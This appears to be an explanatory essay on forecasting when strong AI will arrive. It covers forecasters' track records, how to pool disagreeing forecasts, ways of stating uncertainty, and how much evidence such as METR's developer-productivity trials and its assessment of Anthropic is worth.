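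Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later. The 2016 panel had looked excellent because six milestones arrived earlier than its median predictions and six later. Nine arrived earlier than the 2022 panel's medians and none later, and eight of the nine came before the dates by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance of arriving. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. Within about three months, ChatGPT met five more that they had put four to ten years away. Forecasters may therefore score well only because their habitual answer happened to suit the year they gave it.

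The heads of AI labs have tended to make the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as missed, including Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its tally is not a representative sample. Amodei says his came true inside Anthropic, though Zvi still counts it as wrong. Todd thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done well. A forecast that comes true a year late is graded as a miss, but its error is far smaller than that of the 2054 forecast.

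The AI 2027 scenario also did fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had forecast were changing about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. They graded their own work and chose how to weight the measures, but they at least published predictions specific enough to grade.

### The 2022 tournament

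Superforecasters, who did badly in Todd's scoring, had also forecast AI timelines in an earlier contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months of forecasting and argument. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results. Both groups forecast when a single publicly known system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an Atari game in 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters' 90% interval started in 2035, which implies a 5% chance of such a system before then.

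Most of these forecasters had never faced questions like this, and their inexperience shows in their inconsistent answers. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparable transformation, and the superforecasters' median estimate of its probability by 2070 was only 13%. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. They also gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070 but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which is inconsistent because the longer period includes the shorter one.

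The organisers used "reciprocal scoring" to pay for accuracy even on questions that would not resolve for decades. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, which encourages effort but cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. Hadshar warns that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mostly in geopolitics and economics, and that there is little evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Metaculus has a similar weakness, according to Alexander's figures. Its forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points on a standard score across all yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 on questions about AI.

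### From eighteen months to the final date

If one forecaster gave the AI progress observed since 2025 a probability of 20% and another gave it 5%, then by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust the first four times as much on benchmarks. This extra trust carries over to the first forecaster's date for AGI only if the same belief about AI lies behind both their benchmark forecast and their AGI forecast.

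Forecasters' disagreements about near-term milestones often don't match their disagreements about AGI. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. Superforecasters expected to wait about half as long as the experts for this milestone, but their AGI median was earlier by only three years out of twenty-four. Erdil and Kokotajlo could also agree on every benchmark score for the next year and still disagree about whether AI that improves its own software will cause rapidly accelerating progress.

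Benchmarks may also be the wrong evidence. If Naam is right that AI's progress on real work lags behind its test scores, forecasters who underestimated the scores could still be right about automation. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That is evidence for later dates if transformative AI is defined by its economic effects.

The recent record counts heavily against some positions. Forecasters who expected strong AI to take decades because AI could not do original mathematics no longer have that reason. The record is much weaker evidence against a long delay between AI that can do research and AI that can do every job.

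### Combining two forecasts

A person who trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally still needs to combine their forecasts into one probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The simplest way is to average them. With 20% for Erdil and 50% (rounded down) for Kokotajlo, the average is 35%.

The main alternative averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and for two forecasters the rule is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root:

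pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂)

Erdil's odds are 0.25 and Kokotajlo's are 1. The pooled odds are √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%.

Whether we average probabilities or log odds hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when one forecaster is nearly certain. If a sceptic who says 1% took Erdil's place, averaging probabilities would give 25.5% and averaging log odds would give 9%. A sceptic who says 0% would bring the log odds result to zero whatever anyone else thought.

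Averaging log odds handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a report appears that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds should then quadruple, so Erdil moves to 50% and Kokotajlo to 80%. Averaging their log odds gives 67% whether they update before or after pooling. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% if they update first and 68% if they pool first.

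Averaging probabilities gives the right answer when one of two forecasters has the correct picture and nobody knows which. If Kokotajlo and Erdil are equally likely to be right about the software loop, the probability of an explosion is 35%. AI Impacts averages probabilities when it combines respondents' curves, and the AI Futures Project does the same with the results of its three methods. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports medians, which don't change if the most extreme answers become more extreme.

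### Shared sources

Both rules give an answer between the two forecasts. If the forecasters have independent evidence, the right answer may lie outside that range. Suppose that both men once gave the explosion 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that separate discoveries then moved Erdil to 20% and Kokotajlo to 50%. Erdil's evidence multiplied his odds by 2.25 and Kokotajlo's multiplied his by 9. Someone who learned of both discoveries should multiply by both factors:

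1/9 × 2.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%

If the forecasters instead read the same report and interpreted it differently, multiplying would count the report twice, and a figure near 35% would make sense. So the same two forecasts can justify 35% or 69%, depending on whether they rest on the same evidence.

In late 2026, much of the early camp's evidence came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. It was the biggest influence on the new forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and Zvi describes many others revising their dates in response to it. He thinks they should have revised them months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people sounding the alarm belong to a small social circle, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. They also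 read and defer to one another, as Kokotajlo did when he lengthened his doubling time for coding uplift.

A standard formula shows how little a crowd adds in this situation. If *n* forecasters' errors have the same size and an average correlation of *r*, their mean is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With ten people and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding a thousand more would not raise it above 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but a dozen people who changed their minds in the same fortnight are clearly not a dozen pieces of evidence.

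Those who expect later dates share sources too. During the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters argued in teams, and the spread of their medians for the AI system described above shrank by 38%. Presumably some of this narrowing came from learning and some from conformity. Asking each forecaster what they know that the others don't is therefore more useful than counting how many people hold each view.

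### From disagreement to breadth

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts means everyone should hold a broad distribution over when strong AI will arrive. The argument depends on several premises, some weaker than others.

Well-informed people disagree about when strong AI will arrive, but less than their headline numbers suggest. Ord points out that in 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their curves overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. He thinks much of the public argument comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. This slightly weakens Ord's premise that well-informed people disagree, but it supports his conclusion, because it means that many of the experts already hold broad distributions.

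Next, the people who disagree must be epistemic peers, meaning people about equally likely to be right. Ord says that in a dispute between peers, the other person sees more clearly half the time. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't help a forecaster identify their peers. A conference author who first thought about timelines when a survey arrived is not Erdil's peer on this question. Someone who has read the redacted parts of METR's report knows things that Erdil may not. Track records don't identify peers either, because they are such weak evidence of who will be right about the final date. A forecaster can reasonably discount many survey respondents, but it is hard to see what evidence Kokotajlo and Erdil could both accept as grounds for either to discount the other.

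Ord's argument also depends on the premise that a peer's disagreement should change a person's view even after that person has examined the peer's reasons. Yudkowsky would object that a forecast based on a mistake deserves no weight, however clever the forecaster. When titotal found errors in the AI 2027 model, the sensible response was to fix them rather than average the old date with the new one. But nobody has found a comparable error that settles the dispute over the software loop. Discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement on such questions. In the 2022 tournament, the spread of the AI specialists' medians for the same system grew by 35% after months of discussion, though there were only nine specialists. When two careful people can't find the mistake in each other's reasoning, each has some reason to suspect a mistake in their own.

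The last premise is that giving weight to other views makes a distribution broader, and whether it does depends on the pooling rule. Take two confident forecasters, one with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2042 and the other with one from 2048 to 2062. If each has a bell-shaped (logistic) curve, the rules give

| Rule | Median | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the probabilities | 2045 | 2031 to 2059 |
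| Average the log odds | 2045 | 2038 to 2052 |

Averaging log odds leaves the interval at 14 years, as narrow as either forecaster's, and centres it on a period that both consider unlikely. Averaging probabilities doubles the interval's width. Ord favours the second method when he suggests mixing the three experts' distributions, and this seems right for AI timelines because forecasters mainly disagree about which picture of AI research is correct. If the software loop either accelerates or dies out, a date in the middle may be less likely than an early or late one.

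The argument still gives anyone without decisive private evidence a reason to include both the late 2020s and the 2040s in their forecast. It gives less support to the smooth single hump that Ord draws, because combining two rival views can produce one peak in the next few years and another much later. It also doesn't determine how long the right tail should be. Ord's 80% interval runs to a hundred years from now. Disagreement alone would justify a range that long only if one gave considerable weight to answers like AI Impacts' 2098 for every occupation, and the same researchers gave 2042 when asked about tasks.

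## One number, a range or no number

People who ask when strong AI will arrive usually want a single year. After weighing the models, the priors and other people's views, a forecaster can name a year, give a probability distribution, give several distributions without choosing among them, or decline to give probabilities.

### Naming a year

A single year is easy to remember and repeat, and it may jolt someone who had assumed that strong AI was generations away. But it doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks that year is. In his essay for Forethought, Ord discusses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which had a median four years away. He thinks almost everyone who heard "4 years" would take it to mean between three and five years. Kokotajlo gave 35% to the next presidential term, which contains that whole range, so he thought it at least 65% likely that AI would arrive outside the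 range. Ord adds that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but most hear it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

The scenario *AI 2027* has a single year in its title, but by the time it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it would have been annoying to change.

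Far more people saw the title than the explanation. That November, when Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term and never had been. He also reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, felt misled. Marcus had his own reasons for thinking AGI was far off, but Kokotajlo's change of mind did not justify ruling it out during Trump's term. Early the next year, Kokotajlo still gave a 28% chance that it would arrive in that period.

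In January 2026 the Irish Examiner said in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had rolled back his "timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its forecasters' old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's mode had moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the old mode with the new median gives a delay of about three and a half years. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

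Kokotajlo and colleagues defended concrete predictions on the grounds that other people can check years later who was right. That is a good reason to put dates in a scenario, and they have been able to grade theirs, but it is a weaker reason to put a date in the title. Ord worries that if 2027 passes without strong AI, people will write off everyone associated with the scenario. If strong AI does arrive that year, many will call the title a prophecy, which would also be a mistake, since Kokotajlo and colleagues thought a later date more likely than not.

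A forecast that gives a single year can also leave unclear what is being predicted. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the company's descriptions leave key aspects of the term undefined. The prediction might mean AI that barely qualifies, or AI that fully matches the company's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

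### Describing the whole distribution

Ord and the AI Futures Project publish full curves, showing the chances of both early and late arrival. Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his curve to a smart policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when strong AI will arrive. It could be next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord concedes that "no idea" undersells the forecast, but thinks it a much better summary than "4 years".

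Numbers are also less ambiguous than phrases like "very unlikely". *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers gave widely varying interpretations of such phrases. Numbers can also record a gradual change of mind. Hickman's example is the period before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Metaculus forecasters raised the chance of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% by 11 February. Over the same weeks, a *Foreign Policy* article argued that Russia probably wouldn't invade, and an Al Jazeera article said that it would not. This is one favourable case, and Hickman worked for Metaculus.

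People can still react very differently to the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for Normal Tech gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would have used that word only for a probability about a thousand times lower.

The main thing a distribution hides is how firmly the forecaster holds it. Someone can give 50% to a coin toss and 50% to AGI by 2031, but no news is likely to change the first figure, and one report might change the second a great deal. The AI Futures Project published its forecasters' past medians for AGI, which give some idea of how much they move:

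| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2021 Lifland gave AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and four years later he thought this more likely than not. The medians have kept moving since January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Zvi quoted Lifland as saying that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had gone from about 2030 to 2027. It is reasonable for forecasters to change their minds, but someone making a ten-year plan needs to know that the curve may look quite different in six months, which a short history of past medians shows better than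 the curve itself.

### Keeping several distributions

Some statisticians and philosophers think weak evidence cannot justify any single probability distribution. They recommend keeping every distribution the evidence allows and asserting only what is true under all of them. This approach is called imprecise probability, and the statistician Peter Walley defended it at length in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

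Take someone who can't decide whether to start Laplace's rule in 1956, which gives strong AI a 12% chance within ten years, or in 2012, which gives 40%. Instead of averaging, this person reports "12% to 40%". Now suppose a ministry is considering a programme that will save £10 million if strong AI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. Whether the range helps depends on the price:

| Cost of programme | Expected gain at 12% | Expected gain at 40% | Decision |
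| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1 million | £0.2 million | £3 million | Fund it |
| £3 million | −£1.8 million | £1 million | No ranking |
| £5 million | −£3.8 million | −£1 million | Don't fund it |

At £1 million or £5 million, the ministry doesn't need to settle the argument about start dates. At £3 million, the range doesn't settle whether to fund the programme. The ministry could average the two figures to get 26%, which is below the 30% at which the programme breaks even, but this gives both start dates equal weight. If the ministry gave the 2012 start a weight of more than about 64%, it should fund the programme.

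The main drawback of this approach is that it can fail to rank options, and the problem gets worse as the range widens. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone accepts the full range from the earlier table of priors, 3% to 65%. A bookmaker offers them a bet that wins £15 if strong AI arrives within ten years and loses £10 if it doesn't, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so this person may turn down both, even though taking both guarantees a profit of £5.

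A defender can reasonably reply that anyone who expects both bets should evaluate them together, but real decisions rarely come in such neat pairs. The ends of the range are also as arbitrary as a single number, since nobody has shown that 3% is allowed and 2% isn't. In reporting a forecast, a range of probabilities is most helpful when the forecaster can name the disagreement that produces it, as with the two start dates. Some decision rules don't need a single distribution, but anyone using them must also choose how cautious to be.

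### Giving no number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because neither past cases nor theory supports such figures and nobody can demonstrate skill at estimating them. A forecaster could have an excellent record and still vastly overstate remote risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with 95% confidence under a logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy.

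They also appeal to political legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They don't object to companies or individuals using such forecasts privately.

The point about skill applies only partly to dates. People who disagree about AI timelines are usually arguing over figures like 20% and 50%, and errors of that size show up quickly. After about twenty independent questions about events that happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 50% has about a 95% chance of scoring worse than one who always says 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable", and accept that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. Near and distant forecasts are also somewhat linked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*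 found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But strong AI will arrive only once, and questions about AI are far from independent.

The lack of past cases and tested theory affects date forecasts just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor give the attempt to work out AGI's needs from the brain's computations as one example of a shaky deduction. They also raise the problem of definitions. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with this forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question only required AI to do well in exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

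Narayanan and Kapoor were willing to accept weaker grounds for milestone forecasts because they had modest uses in mind, such as preparing for economic disruption. But in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. A pause restricts what people may do, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a government that imposed one because of such a forecast would need to give the public a much better justification than a forecaster's record on benchmarks.

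The usual objection to giving no number is that every plan implies some odds. Hickman notes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies compatible with "a range of possible estimates" of the risk, and asks what range they mean. A ministry that turns down the £3 million programme purely on expected savings is acting as if strong AI has less than a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, whether or not anyone writes that down. This seems right, but knowing that the implied probability is below 30% doesn't give anyone grounds for saying 12% instead of 25%, or for expecting the public to trust either figure.

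Writing the odds down as numbers lets others find mistakes that they couldn't catch if every estimate were just "very unlikely". Hickman describes an imaginary person who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person also gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid, and would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. Those figures can't all be right, because the attack alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total.

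### Two misuses of uncertainty

Scott Alexander coined the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the inference that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, and that disaster from AI is one distant possibility among many. Alexander says people reasoned the same way about timelines for years, assuming strong AI was a long way off because they could not tell when it would arrive.

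One defence of the inference is that unusual events are rare, so anyone without strong evidence should expect things to continue as normal. Alexander answers with the example of an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, for which there is no base rate. For AI, people can choose whichever base rate they like. Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, but more intelligent species have, he says, always replaced their predecessors. Another defence is that if strong AI could arrive in any of the next hundred years, the chance that it arrives in the next five is only 5%. This assumes that every year is equally likely, which is a substantial claim about AI and doesn't follow from ignorance.

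Alexander's own rule, to give 50% to a statement about which one knows nothing, doesn't work for dates either. Someone who applied it to both "before 2035" and "before 2045" would leave no chance of arrival in the decade between. Cowen is right that long arguments about an unforeseeable future can make people too confident. That is a reason to distrust any forecaster who is 99% sure that AI will, or won't, arrive by 2030.

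The second misuse is to use a wide range as an excuse to pick the date that suits one's plans. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also think it might not. He expects many government ministers to treat AI this way. Others have reasons to prefer an early date. Marcus complained that *AI 2027* was practically marketing material for companies that raise money by persuading investors that AGI is imminent. In either case, a fair test is to ask what the person would do if AI arrived at the other end of the range.

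### A model statement

For most audiences, three dates are a reasonable compromise between a lone year and a graph, provided that the definition and assumptions come with them. A ministry might publish the following forecast, in which the figures are invented to show the form:

> The ministry is forecasting when AI will first match top human experts at virtually all work that people can do on a computer. It will count this as having happened when most members of an independent panel agree that such a system exists, whether or not it is on sale. The ministry gives a 10% chance that this happens by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2070, allowing for the possibility that governments slow development. The early dates rest mainly on METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, and the late ones on AI's weaker performance in messy real work and the chance that research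 hits a bottleneck. The ministry would move these dates earlier if similar evidence of acceleration came from a second company, and later if AI improved little at real work over a year. It will review the forecast on 1 June 2027 and publish the old figures beside the new ones.

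## Deciding whether better evidence is worth its price

A ministry with a forecast like this one may be able to buy better evidence before it commits to a plan. A million-pound study is worth buying if it prevents a much more expensive mistake, but even a survey that costs a few thousand pounds is a waste of money if no answer would change the plan.

### Two plans and a study

The value of information is how much a decision can be expected to improve because a piece of evidence arrives first. Suppose the ministry must choose between a crash programme, Plan A, and a slower one, Plan B, and gives early arrival a 30% chance. The payoffs could be in millions of pounds:

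| | AI comes early (30%) | AI comes late (70%) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Plan B | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

Plan B is the best choice given what the ministry knows now. If the ministry could learn which case is true before choosing, it would pick A in the early case and B in the late one, for an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. That is 3.0 more than it expects from plan B now, so no study can be worth more than 3.0.

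Suppose a study gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. Its result will be "early" with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and half of those results will be correct. At even odds, Plan A has an expected value of 6 and Plan B has 4, so after an "early" result the ministry should switch from B to A, for an expected gain of 2. After a "late" result it should stay with B. The study is therefore worth 0.42 × 2 = 0.84.

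| How often the study is right | Chance of early arrival after an "early" result | Best plan after that result | Value of the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | A | 3.0 |
| 70% | 50% | A | 0.84 |
| 60% | 39% | A | 0.12 |
| 55% | 34% | B | 0 |

The study in the last row provides information, since an "early" result raises the probability of early AI from 30% to 34%. But Plan A is better only above 37.5%, so the ministry would choose Plan B whatever the result and should pay nothing for the study. Moving from 30% to 37.5% means multiplying the odds by 1.4, so a finding can change the ministry's choice only if it is more than 1.4 times as likely when AI is coming early as when it is coming late.

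Evidence is most valuable to people who can hardly decide between their plans, so a study's value to the ministry also depends on the probability it first gives to early arrival. If that were 10%, the study that is right 70% of the time would be worth nothing. At 37.5%, it would be worth 1.5, and even the study that is right 55% of the time would be worth almost 0.4.

Delay also reduces the value of a study. If the 70% study takes a year, and a year's wait cuts the payoff of both plans by a tenth, the study's value falls from 0.84 to about 0.2. If the wait cuts the payoff by more than 13%, the ministry does better to act at once.

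### Paying developers to work without AI

An experiment can measure how much AI already speeds up programmers, which is one input to timelines. In the uplift model, lowering today's speedup from 2 to 1.1 delays the Automated Coder by 17 months.

METR ran such an experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the study's abstract.

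METR paid developers $150 an hour. If each task took about two hours, their pay totaled roughly $74,000, which is little for a result that contradicted both the experts and the participants. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and the result applied only to experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

A larger trial began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are the uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04 that Kokotajlo knew of when he settled on 2.

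By then, many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Some ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

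METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably higher than the measured one, and that its data were only very weak evidence of how much had changed since early 2025. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) assumed deliberately generous speed-ups for the tasks and developers missing from the data, and still estimated a speed-up of only about 20%. That makes an enormous hidden effect less likely. However, the reanalysis had to base its guesses on developers who agreed to take part, and the keenest AI users may be unlike any of them.

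METR is considering several changes to its trials. Randomising whole developers instead of tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimates less precise. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also help, but the work would be less like their real jobs. Shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay might keep reluctant developers in the study. Paying developers in the second trial at the original rate would have cost about $240,000 instead of $80,000, and persuading people to work without AI gets more expensive as AI improves.

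### Asking people, or counting their code

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about three times as fast. Respondents recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, METR was timing developers who thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. That result doesn't refute the survey, because the groups and the questions differed, but it is a reason to want evidence beyond recollections.

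Anthropic's informal staff polls gave far higher figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report had made similar criticisms of an earlier survey, objecting to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. Enthusiastic staff would probably give high answers whether strong AI was two years away or fifteen, so such a poll may well fall short of the factor of 1.4.

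Another approach, which costs almost nothing, starts from a company's output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, but AI can easily write more lines than a job needs. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

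### Results that would change forecasters' minds

Before paying for a measurement, a buyer can ask forecasters how each possible result would change their forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, soon after the release of GPT-5. The pilot asked participants for the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning that effective compute grows by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

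| What forecasters suppose | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing further | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects would multiply the superforecasters' odds by about 2.5 and leave the experts' almost unchanged. The same test could therefore be worth a lot to a government that listens to superforecasters and very little to one that already agrees with the experts. (These are medians from 18 people, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.)

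Both groups thought they would learn little from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take people about a day, because many already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. For example, suppose a forecaster gives the acceleration a 20% chance and is 90% sure that AI will pass a test. Even if a failure would rule out the acceleration, a pass can raise the forecast only to 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. A result that nearly everyone expects is therefore hardly worth paying for.

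Some disagreements would remain whatever a benchmark showed. The experts gave a median chance above 18% to each of four extreme social events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and the gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

Month-long projects are informative partly because they require research judgement. OpenAI has tried a cheaper way to study that judgement, which is to ask its researchers where their ideas came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the people who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited humans with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well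 only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handled later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These are recollections too, although remembering who proposed something is probably easier than estimating how long a job would have taken without AI. Some of the same researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced work that needed close checking. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

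### Harder tests cost more

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why AI measurements stop being useful. Soon after researchers publish a benchmark, AIs learn to get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between new models. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend through both. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by putting tasks from three test suites on one scale.

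That solution gets more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay skilled people to complete longer tasks. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a two-hour task costs $300, and one attempt at a month-long project of 160 hours costs $24,000. Having three people attempt each of thirty tasks would cost $27,000 for two-hour tasks and over $2 million for month-long projects. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the cost of timing people on tasks of that length rises eightfold a year. Timing people on a month-long project also takes at least a month, and judging the result may need a panel of experts. There may be a newer model to test by then.

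Studies of past technologies do not have this problem, because the records remain available. Davidson needed mainly his own time to compile his list of ambitious technologies. But finding that such projects typically take decades does little to show whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045, because the finding is almost as likely in either case. History is more useful for estimating the delay between an invention and its effects. The economist Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Evidence of such delays helps in forecasting a milestone defined by economic growth, such as a jump in world output, but is little help in predicting when a laboratory will have the technology.

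### Evidence inside the companies

The most influential evidence of late 2026 took surprisingly little work to collect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time on the project. Many organisations could afford the same study, but they would need Anthropic to give them access.

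The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

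METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Infobae cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like a speed-up. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The economists and METR could both be partly right if the extra money was spent on things other than larger training runs.

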